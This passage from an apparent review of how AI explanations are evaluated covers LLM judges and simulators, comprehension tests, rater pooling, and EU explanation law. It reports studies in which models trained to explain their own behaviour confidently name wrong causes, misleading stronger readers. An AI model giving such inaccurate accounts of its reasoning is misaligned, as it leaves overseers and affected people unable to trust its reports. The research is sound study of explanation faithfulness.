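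Trace length, which also influences human raters, depended on whether Hase and Potts used the rewrites. With the reward alone, the average trace grew from 137 words to 187. With the rewrites added, it stayed at about 133 words, and the traces were more useful on new cues. Longer traces were therefore one way to earn the reward, but they weren't necessary.

### Explanations that help some readers and mislead others

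Planted cues are convenient because the researcher knows what to look for. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for causes of odd behaviour in ordinary use. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. A program edited the prompt and reran the model. When it renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

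The researchers collected tens of thousands of such investigations and wrote up each one as a report, with the likely causes and the edits that supported them. They then trained two other models to produce such reports about their own behaviour. To test the explanations, they asked five LLM simulators whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Each simulator answered with and without the explanation.

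Before training, the models' explanations didn't help any simulator. After training, they helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific causes and edits, but were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose when an explanation was wrong.

The training didn't reward predictability, so this result doesn't show that such a reward fails. The models learned to imitate good reports, which is closer to learning what an explanation should look like. Because the same pipeline wrote the reports, the models also had little chance to learn which claims would fail on new cases. In another experiment that supports this reading, Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour,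 using the measured result as the right answer. That skill carried over to new conversations and to planted cues.

The result also differs from the positive one that Mayne and colleagues reported, probably in part because the tasks differ. Mayne and colleagues used short profiles that listed a few facts, and the next case changed at most two of them. Karvonen and colleagues studied long conversations with many possible causes, where a sensible-sounding explanation is more likely to name the wrong cause. A refused loan is more like the short profiles if the bank's model uses ten fields from a form, and more like the long conversations if the model reads bank statements and emails.

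The choice of reader matters for training as well as testing. If a developer had used one of the weak simulators to compute the reward, these confident explanations would have raised the reward, and the model would have been trained to write more of them. With a strong simulator, they would have lowered it. The developer would need to know which kind of simulator the bank's applicants resemble before using either to compute the reward.

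## Language models in place of human raters and readers

A developer can use a language model in place of a human rater or a human reader. An LLM judge reads an explanation and rates it. An LLM simulator reads the explanation and then takes a comprehension test. Some papers call both judges, but validating them as substitutes for people requires different evidence for each.

A judge should rank explanations as people's ratings would, and a simulator's predictions should improve most with the explanations that teach people most. A high test score isn't enough, because a simulator that predicts 95% of a bank's decisions whichever explanation it reads can't help the bank choose which one to send.

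A language model judge that matched human ratings perfectly would still be only as good as those ratings. In the invented loan case, it would choose the letter over the more useful rule, as most raters did.

If the match is only rough, the judge's scores could have almost any relationship with comprehension. Let *a* be the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings, and *b* the correlation between those ratings and test results. The correlation between the judge's scores and test results must then lie between these limits:

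*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose *a* is .7 and *b* is .4, a value of *b* near the best that the curve experiment found for any rating. The judge's correlation with test results could then be anywhere from −.37 to .93. The judge could be a better guide than people if it differs from their ratings mainly where length or jargon misled them, or it could give higher scores to explanations that lead to worse test results. Test results are needed to find out which is true, because agreement with ratings is compatible with both.

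### How closely judges match human ratings

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of prediction models from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone take the right next step). As a check, 48 people rated explanations of a prediction about one telephone customer. The main comparison used four text explanations. Across the 32 pairs of average ratings (one for each explanation on each quality), the rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and people's was .693.

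That figure reflects differences between the qualities being rated as well as differences between explanations. Across all the text explanations it rated, GPT-5.4's scores averaged 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability. If people also rate such explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the 32 pairs will correlate even if the judge's scores don't separate good explanations from bad ones.

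A developer choosing between explanations needs to know how well the language model judge's ratings correlate with people's on each quality, and these correlations varied widely. The judge ranked the four explanations exactly as people did for simplicity and transparency, but almost in reverse for actionability (a correlation of −.894). These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only four explanations, and a random ranking of four has a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's exactly.

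The judge's ratings of faithfulness correlated only weakly (−.127) with one direct test of it. In this test, the researchers removed the features that each explanation identified as most important and measured how much the model's output changed. Ratings correlated much more strongly, at up to .749, with how stable an explanation was when the input changed slightly.

The judge's ratings may partly reflect each method's reputation, because the prompt named the method behind each explanation. The method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, with SHAP rated highest. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human raters also applies to the judge, because it was given the explanation and some background but had no access to the model's reasoning.

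*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with 38 runs each of GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The task was to use flower measurements to tell two species of iris apart. The people and models got a LIME explanation, a set of similar flowers or no explanation, and then rated what they had seen on five statements.

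People and both models rated the two kinds of explanation, LIME and similar flowers, differently from having no explanation. GPT-4o's ratings also differed significantly between LIME and similar flowers on all five statements, but people's ratings did not on any of them. A developer who relied on GPT-4o would have chosen one kind of explanation over the other without support from these people's ratings.

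The difference was significant partly because GPT-4o's answers hardly varied. The F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, was 5,385 for GPT-4o's understandability ratings and 22.9 for people's. An F that high on a five-point scale requires a standard deviation of about 0.2 points or less within each condition, so the 38 runs were more like one rater answering repeatedly than 38 different raters.

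### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a procedure for testing whether a model could replace an individual human rater, which a correlation between average ratings doesn't show. The procedure leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. It needs at least three human raters and a modest sample, such as 50 to 100 explanations.

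Suppose three people and a model label 100 explanations "clear" or "unclear", and we compare the model with the first person by how well each agrees with the other two people. The model and the first person do equally well on 70 explanations, the model does better on 12, and the person does better on 18. The model is therefore at least as good as the person on 82% of the explanations, and the person is at least as good as the model on 88%, a gap of 6 percentage points.

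Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to do slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points when the raters are experts and 10 when they are crowd workers. The model counts as beating a rater if the data rule out a gap as large as the allowance, and it passes if it beats at least half the raters. With 100 explanations, the true gap in this example could plausibly be as large as 15 points, so the model would beat this person if they were an expert but not if they were a crowd worker.

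A model that passes matches the rater pool's ratings about as well as a typical member of the pool does, within the allowance. This helps a developer who has already decided to collect ratings and wants to pay for fewer of them.

One test of whether a model can replace human raters leaves out one person and compares how often the model and that person agree with the remaining raters. Passing this test doesn't show that the ratings are worth collecting, because a model can pass by sharing the raters' preference for long explanations. The test is also easier to pass when the raters are unreliable. If they answered at random, a model that also answered at random would agree with the remaining raters as often as the person left out, and with enough items it would pass.

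### Repeating human studies with language models

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) examined both ratings and tasks by running 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, through adapted versions of five human studies. They computed a rank correlation for each model in each study. The table shows the averages across the 14 models.

| Study | What the model did | What was compared | Average correlation |
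|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Answered questions about new cases | 3 conditions | .71 |
| Reliance | Classified cases with or without AI advice | 3 conditions | .67 |
| Model improvement | Changed a classifier's training data to make it more accurate | 3 conditions | .57 |
| Film recommendations | Rated how likely it was to watch a film | 6 conditions | .76 |
| Loan advice | Rated how willing it was to follow a plan | 200 plans | .51 |

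In the first three studies, a correlation for one model means little because three conditions can appear in only six orders. One matches the human order exactly, and two others differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a correlation of .5. A model that ordered the conditions at random would therefore get at least .5 half the time.

The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck, since 39 of the 42 correlations in these three studies were positive. But the models may have learned from similar text, so the 42 results are not independent. Performance also varied by task. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly in the teaching and reliance studies, but its correlation with the human order was −.50 for model improvement.

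The human rankings are also uncertain. In the teaching study, people averaged 63.6% accuracy with one kind of explanation, 61.4% with another and 59.0% with neither. A repeat of the study could rank these conditions differently, and the researchers' margins of error don't account for that.

The loan figure shows that the models were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes. People in the original study had shown the same tendency, but the figure doesn't compare the models with a human ranking. A model could share the tendency and still differ from people on which plan was best.

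Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which a model will rank two explanations as people do, even if its scores are wrong:

|error for first − error for second| < |human gap between first and second|

Suppose readers correctly predict 75% of the bank's decisions with a table and 65% with a chart. A simulator that scores 90% and 83% is 15 points too high for the table and 18 too high for the chart. These errors differ by 3 points, less than the 10-point gap between the readers' scores, so the simulator still ranks the table first. Another simulator, whose training covered how banks lend, scores 95% with both. Its errors differ by 10 points, the same as the readers' gap, so it shows no advantage for the table.

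A second reliance task, which used short biographies, had a related problem. The models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues moved those results to an appendix and recommended caution with text classification.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

*ConSim* also used text classification, with language models as simulators in place of human readers. It compared explanations based on concepts, patterns extracted from a classifier's internal activity. Each explanation described the concepts in words and showed how strongly they counted for or against a class. GPT-4o-mini took the forward simulation test in 24,560 settings for about $7, far more settings than any human study could cover. Different simulators ranked the explanation methods consistently, which is evidence of reliability, but the paper says that simulators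 do not replace studies with people.

Two members of that team and new co-authors found that simulators could do well without using the explanations (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*). They tested four small language models on six text datasets, using LIME scores and written rationales as well as concepts. As in *ConSim*, the test was balanced so that the classifier was wrong on half the texts.

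In the simplest condition, the simulators saw the task and the class names but no examples or explanations. They still matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets. Only 10 of the classifier's 20 outputs are correct, so matching 14 (70%) requires matching at least 4 of its errors.

This shows a weakness in balanced tests, which remove the advantage of knowing the right answers only if the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Here the mistakes were evidently related, perhaps because some texts are ambiguous for any reader. This could also happen with people if they make mistakes on the same loan applications as the bank's model.

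Explanations added little to the simulators' scores. Concepts generally raised the score by 1 to 3 points for three of the four simulators. LIME scores reliably helped only one simulator, and rationales helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

On film reviews, the simulators mostly labeled the reviews by their actual sentiment instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the class names, each simulator identified the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. In another test, Poché and colleagues instructed a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when its own answer differed, and this generally lowered its score.

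One comparison suggests that an explanation's content could matter very little. The task was to classify biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. For dentists, one method's main concept consisted of words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another's consisted of academic words such as "Professor", which counted against the dentist class. The average score was .712 with both methods.

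These results could mean that the simulators ignored the explanations or that the explanations contained little useful information. Poché and colleagues favour the first possibility but say they can't rule out the second. Researchers could distinguish between them by explaining a classifier with a strange rule that no reader would guess. A simulator that used the explanation would follow the rule, while one that relied on its own knowledge would keep giving sensible answers.

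The iris study shows that bypassing explanations can make a simulator's results differ from people's. Having an explanation affected how accurately people named the species, but made no significant difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. In every condition, people and GPT-4o also saw the average measurements of both species, so GPT-4o may have used those instead of the explanations. A developer who tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that the explanations made no difference.

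### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* tried to prevent simulators from using their own knowledge by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0". A simulator that recognises a biography as a surgeon's still needs the examples or the explanation to work out which label means "surgeon".

Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They devised an explanation that only names the class, for example by giving the concept "surgeon" for "Class_0", and contains nothing about how the classifier decides. It scored about the same as no explanation when the classes had their ordinary names, but when the names were hidden it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

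This is a form of label leakage. The uninformative explanation reveals which word each label stands for, so the simulator can classify the texts itself. A human reader who can see the class names doesn't need that information. Removing the names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "operates on patients" would also identify the surgeon.

The proposed precautions are to include more of the classifier's errors, test a deliberately leaking explanation alongside the real ones, use several simulators, and repeat the test enough to get stable results. Researchers should also report the size of each gain and choose tasks that a language model can't easily solve from general knowledge. The clearest gains in the study came from a dataset of emotions with labels as close as "anger" and "annoyance".

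The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may use explanations better. Larger models may also contain more information about the task and depend less on the explanation. The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues showed that the same explanation can help weak simulators and mislead strong ones.

### Good narratives that did not help

Language models that rate explanations can disagree with language models that stand in for readers of the same kind of text. An earlier study had used language models to turn feature attributions into prose narratives, which received automatic ratings of 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether such narratives helped readers with five tasks. The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives, and they made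 2,730 judgements.

The narratives explained a model's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. In the first task, the readers saw a forecast and judged how far off it was, choosing among four ranges of error. Lukassen and colleagues call this forward simulation, but it is closer to error-finding, because the readers already had the forecast. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the input data, the feature attributions and figures on the model's general accuracy, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the narrative.

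The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with a moderate benefit as well as a larger harm. The task also seems to have been too hard for these readers. The true error was in the second range for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that range would have scored .483. The readers scored lower than that in every condition, which makes the task a poor test of whether a narrative can help.

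Lukassen and colleagues report no gain in accuracy on the other four tasks either. The narratives seemed to make the readers worse at detecting forecasts based on abnormal inputs.

The paper also reports that narratives raised the readers' confidence, and it attributes this to the presence of text rather than its content, based on a placebic control. The first task gives only weak evidence that narratives raised confidence. Average confidence rose from 3.33 out of 5 with the input data alone to 3.81 with the attributions and accuracy figures, then to 3.92 with the narrative. The last increase was not statistically significant.

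These results aren't evidence about human confidence. A language model's confidence here is a number it writes in its answer, and extra text may change that number for reasons that don't apply to people. The accuracy results don't easily transfer to people either. Developers turn attributions into prose for people who find tables of numbers hard to read. GPT-4o can read the table, so a narrative that only restates the numbers may still help a homeowner even if it doesn't help the model.

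The study shows that a judge can rate a text highly even when the text doesn't help a simulator. In the self-learning study by Ai and colleagues, language models also gave high ratings, but the learners, who in that study were people, showed no clear benefit.

### Scoring descriptions of internal features

Researchers also use simulators to score descriptions of a model's internal features, because a large model can have far more features than people could check. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to neurons, which are single units of a network, and researchers now apply the same idea to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

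A language model reads text marked with a neuron's activity and writes a short description of the neuron. Then a language model uses only that description to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of other texts. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and slightly more than 1,000 scored at least .8.

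The score depends on which texts the researcher chooses. Suppose a feature responds to the word "overdue" but is described as "mentions of overdue payments". For simplicity, each phrase gets one number for the feature's activity.

| Phrase | Actual activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue loan payment | 9 | 9 |
| Garden furniture | 0 | 0 |
| Train timetable | 0 | 0 |
| Overdue library book | 8 | 0 |
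| Missed mortgage payment | 0 | 7 |

The correlation is 1 on the first three phrases but about .32 on all five. The two added phrases expose the mistake because one contains the word but not the meaning, and the other expresses the meaning in different words. A test of strong examples and random text could easily leave out such cases.

Even a well-tested description only has to predict when the feature is active. An auditor at the bank also needs to know how the feature affects the decision. A feature for overdue payments might be active on an application but have almost no effect on whether the model refuses it.

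Automatic scores are much more common than evidence that people can use such descriptions. Bills and colleagues asked people to compare descriptions of the same neuron, and the participants tended to prefer the higher-scoring one. That shows some agreement between the score and human preference, but the participants didn't have to predict anything.

In the 2025 study *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, human participants predicted models' answers with the help of explanations based on concepts found by a program. But the test wasn't balanced between the models' right and wrong answers, so it is weak evidence that participants used the concepts to understand the models.

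More recent evidence on how to word descriptions comes from simulators. With one simulator, Poché and colleagues compared labels written by a language model with plain lists of the words that activated each concept most strongly. The lists led to better predictions in five of six kinds of prompt. People might prefer a fluent label to a list of loosely related words, and they might also learn more from it. Researchers could test both possibilities by giving each version to a separate group, asking for ratings, and then having both groups predict how strongly phrases like "overdue library book" activate the concept.

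## Whose judgement makes an explanation acceptable

A comprehension test shows how many readers understood an explanation, but someone must first choose the readers, decide what they need to understand and set the share who must succeed. Ratings involve the same choices, which are easier to overlook because an average rating seems to come from people in general rather than from a particular pool of raters.

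### Groups that rate differently

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used a program to group 206 people by how they rated explanations. Each person had scored 30 counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a model's output. They rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, such as whether the change was feasible and the explanation fair. Some people, for example, gave high ratings to nearly everything, while others gave low ones.

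The clusters contained different proportions of people with machine-learning experience (*p* = .030) and with a medical background (*p* = .016). They did not differ reliably in age, education, familiarity with counterfactual explanations, or understanding of the rating criteria. If none of these six characteristics mattered, two or more of six independent tests would be significant only about 3% of the time. Background therefore probably matters, but neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests, which requires a *p* below about .008. The tests don't show which explanations the doctors or the machine-learning specialists preferred.

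Nearly all raters gave the heavily biased explanations low fairness ratings, and they largely agreed on which changes were feasible. The make-up of the rater pool probably matters most for explanations that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

Preferences also depend on the decision being explained. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, surveyed 698 people in the US about written scenarios that included loans, medical diagnoses, self-driving cars and film recommendations. In one, a bank refuses Jane, a 67-year-old retiree, a loan for home renovations. The survey compared six styles of explanation. One listed every factor in the decision. Three contrasted her refusal with a case in which the loan was approved: another applicant's, her own at an earlier time, or her own in hypothetical circumstances. Two compared her, briefly or in detail, with other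 people who had been refused.

Researchers often recommend contrastive explanations because people explain things to each other that way. Ahn and Alikhani found that contrastive explanations were not, in general, the most preferred or the most understandable. Which style people valued depended on the decision, their own traits and how much mental effort the explanation took. But the respondents were judging a stranger's refusal, and they might have wanted a different kind of explanation if they had been refused themselves.

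In medicine, readers' roles also seem to matter. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients read clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, perhaps because patients want to know what could still change, while physicians want to know what is happening in the body. This fits an earlier study, cited by Domnich and colleagues, in which doctors preferred the explanations that listed the most causes. These results are about satisfaction, so they don't show which explanations either group would have understood better.

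Two groups can favour the same explanation for different reasons. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched simulated robots that gave reasons for their moves in plain English, only announced their next action, or displayed numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers too much. People with an AI background tended to think they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, while people without one tended to take them as a sign of intelligence, even when they couldn't understand them. A developer who saw only the ratings would not know that the numbers had misled both groups, or that each group would need a different correction.

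### What pooling does

Suppose a hospital has two explanations of a model that predicts stroke risk. Version A tells the patient how much lower their blood pressure would have to be for the model to call the risk low. Version B lists the causes behind the prediction. The hospital asks 80 lay people and 20 clinicians to choose, and 65% of the lay people prefer A, compared with 20% of the clinicians. A wins if the hospital counts each person equally, but B wins if it gives the two groups equal weight.

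| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52 + 4 = 56 of 100 choose A | A |
| Equal weight for each group | (65% + 20%) / 2 = 42.5% for A | B |
| At least 30% support in every group | A has 20% among clinicians; B has at least 35% in both groups | B |
| At least 40% support in every group | A has 20% among clinicians; B has 35% among lay people | Neither |
| Juries of six lay people and six clinicians | On average, 5.1 of 12 jurors choose A | Usually B |

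Majority vote is simple and treats each rater equally. But the hospital probably has 80 lay people in its pool because they were easier to recruit, and for no better reason. If clinicians have a weight of *w* and lay people the rest, the share for A is:

share for A = 0.65 × (1 − *w*) + 0.20 × *w* = 0.65 − 0.45*w*

A wins as long as *w* is below one third. In the original pool *w* is 0.2, so A wins, in effect, because of the recruitment budget. A reward model trained on these choices without a record of who made them would also learn to score A higher.

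Equal weighting makes the choice of weights explicit, but somebody still has to define the groups. If the hospital divided its lay people into patients and carers, and both preferred A by the same 65%, three equally weighted groups would give A 50%, even though nobody's preference had changed. Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few people. With only 20 clinicians, the 42.5% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the majority's 56% has a margin of about 9, so neither result is clearly different from a tie.

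If every group must reach a minimum, a large group can't outvote a small one, which matters most when a bad explanation would harm the small group. The drawback is that any group can block every option, as happens here with a 40% minimum. Choices between two versions are also the wrong data for this rule, because the 65% of lay people who preferred A may have found B useless or almost as good. The hospital would do better to set the minimum on a comprehension test, for example by requiring at least 80% of each group to correctly answer the questions that matter to them.

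Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) introduced the jury method in *Jury Learning* to detect abusive online comments, a task on which people often disagree. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system selects raters who fit it, predicts their votes and repeats this with many juries. In a trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the decisions.

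The draw has to be repeated because the result from a single jury depends on chance. If the hospital drew one jury of six lay people and six clinicians from large groups with these preferences, A would win about 18% of the time, B about 61%, and the rest would be ties. Averaging over many juries gives nearly the same answer as weighting the two groups equally. The advantage of using juries is that the developer has to state who is on them, and other people can object to that choice. But with few clinicians in the data, their predicted votes may be little better than guesses.

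The hospital can also avoid pooling by giving A to lay readers and B to clinicians. Then 68 of 100 people (52 lay people and 16 clinicians) get the version they prefer, compared with 56 if everyone gets A. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, recommends something similar. An endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is, a pathologist may need evidence from the tissue, and a patient needs a plain account of what the result means and whether it changes the options. With separate versions, the hospital would have to check that each is faithful to the same model, and a doctor and patient who have read different explanations would still have to discuss one decision.

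### Removing the disagreement

Researchers sometimes remove disagreement between raters from their data. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to withhold predictions it couldn't explain well and leave those decisions to a person. To learn which explanations people find poor, they collected ratings for 1,050 explanations of a football model that estimates the chance of a shot becoming a goal. Five people who both watched and played football rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how consistent it was with their own explanation of the estimate.

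The researchers dropped every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25. They also excluded raters who failed attention checks, gave every explanation the same score, or never marked any feature as misused. After these filters, 718 explanations remained, or 68%. The researchers classed explanations with an average rating below 3 as low quality and the rest as high quality.

If three people give an explanation a 4 and two give it a 1, the standard deviation is about 1.5 and the filter removes the explanation. If all five give it a 3, it stays and counts as high quality. The filter therefore favours explanations that nobody minds over those that some people like and others reject. If the two low ratings came from the only goalkeepers in the group, who had noticed a real mistake about goalkeeping, the filter would also remove the record of that mistake.

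Stradiotti and colleagues had a reason for filtering, since some of the disagreement was surely carelessness and random labels make training harder. In pilot studies, raters tended to score the same explanation consistently when they saw it again. This is reassuring, but it also suggests that some disagreements between raters were real differences of opinion. Five ratings per explanation are too few to reliably distinguish careless raters from those who sincerely disagree.

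The trained program separated low-quality from high-quality explanations with an AUC of .64, where .5 is guessing, and the best alternative reached .53. Those figures cover only the explanations on which people roughly agreed. The contested ones have no single right answer to score against, but they may be the cases that a person should review. Developers could instead keep them and train the program to predict the spread of ratings as well as the average. They could then use Krippendorff's alpha and similar statistics to detect disagreement without removing it.

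### Who could have the final say

A rule for combining votes does not specify who should vote. At least five parties could judge the bank's loan explanations: the developer, the typical user, the domain expert, the person affected, and a regulator or court.

The bank's developers can run the model on any input they like, so they can check whether an explanation is faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue ordinary raters cannot do. The developers are the people most likely to find out if the model relies on postcodes, but they may also gain the most from a letter that hides this or discourages complaints. Even honest developers know too much about the model to notice everything a letter leaves out, and they may care about different things from its readers. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians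 and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's outputs, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures.

A typical user, meaning someone drawn at random from the people who will read the explanation, has a different kind of authority, because an explanation that most of its readers can't use has failed, whatever its author thinks of it. Typical users are also easy to recruit and, as a group, have less of a stake in any one decision. But they are poorly placed to notice when an explanation is wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin disease that explained its reasoning in plain language. Explanations of wrong diagnoses could persuade people, and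 this effect was much weaker, but still present, among those with more clinical training. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which summarises the same study, lay participants were more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

That result supports relying on experts. Radiologists also seem able to make good use of detailed reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with a language model that gave a single diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a press release on the experiment, reports that the 101 participants were most accurate with step-by-step explanations, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI. Part of that gain presumably came from the suggested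 diagnosis rather than the explanation. However, radiologists who saw only a diagnosis or a list did worse than those who saw the reasoning, and they followed wrong suggestions more often when these came as a list. Patients may also want experts to have authority. In a patient survey reported by Hellmich (2025), 70.2% considered it important for medical AI to be explainable and 72.9% wanted physicians to make the final decision.

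Expert approval is still a weak guarantee that an explanation helps. Wagner and Schlippe's *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which half trusted false AI diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested. The physicians rated a box around the relevant area plus a written report as the most understandable. The survey had no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations caused the misplaced trust, but they evidently didn't prevent it. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that clinicians in Xu's study improved by 17.7% with explanations written by a language model and by 25.8% with the bare prediction. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that the explanations helped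 more than the prediction alone.

Experts can also prefer an explanation because it agrees with them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fit the way they already thought about a case, and one doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four wanted plausible explanations that could either support or challenge their view. A clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would look at an explanation only when the prediction differed from their own judgement. This is a sensible way to save time, but an expert who does this will miss cases where they and the model make the same mistake.

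Experts also have their own interests. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes how physicians order extra tests and refer patients to specialists partly to protect themselves against malpractice claims. A physician may approve of an explanation that would look good in court, even if a shorter one would help the patient more. Experts in medicine or lending also don't necessarily understand the model.

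The refused applicant bears the consequences of the decision, and she may know things that nobody else does, such as that her debt in the earlier example was a student loan with two payments left. She needs the explanation to decide whether to appeal, correct a mistake in her data or pay off a debt first. If it doesn't help her do any of these, it is inadequate for her, even if many raters liked it. But her interest in the outcome may lead her to reject an accurate explanation because she hates the result, or to accept another because it spares her feelings. She also can't tell from her own letter whether the bank treats other applicants the same way. She is therefore better placed to judge what she needs to find out than whether the explanation is true.

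A regulator or court can force a bank to disclose how its model works and set one minimum standard for all banks. It can also protect a small group that any vote would ignore. But courts see few cases, usually after the harm has happened, and judges, like anyone else, can be misled by plausible explanations. A legal standard can also encourage banks to write explanations to satisfy lawyers.

Each group is best placed to settle a different question. An auditor with access to the model can check the developer's claim that an explanation is faithful. Lending experts and the law can determine whether debt, but not postcode, is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan. Applicants can say what they need to know, and a comprehension test on people like them can show whether an explanation teaches it. A regulator can decide how many people must pass that test. Consulting all of them takes more work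 than asking one group for a rating, but one rating can't settle all these questions.

### What EU law asks for

EU law gives some of this authority to the person affected. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. They can also ask about the significance and expected consequences of such a decision for them.

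The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

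The Court added that it could be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a counterfactual simulation test could check whether readers understood it. By using the words "actually applied", the Court also required something close to faithfulness, so a plausible letter about a careful review would not satisfy it if the letter left out how the model reached its decision. The Court said the purpose of the right is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data-protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

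The judgement sets out in detail what an explanation must contain, but it doesn't require anyone to test the explanation on readers. Guidelines issued in 2018 by the EU's data-protection authorities define "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information. They suggest user panels and readability tests for companies that are unsure whether their information is intelligible. These tests are optional, and the "average" standard doesn't settle what happens to readers who need more help.

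Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that deployers can understand. If the bank buys its model, these instructions are for the bank's staff, not the applicant. Article 86 is closer to what the applicant needs. It covers decisions based on the output of most types of high-risk system that the Act lists, including those that assess creditworthiness. People significantly affected by such a decision, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the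 final decision with the system's help.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The start date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a separate chapter, which applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A refused applicant may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86 in practice until December 2027.

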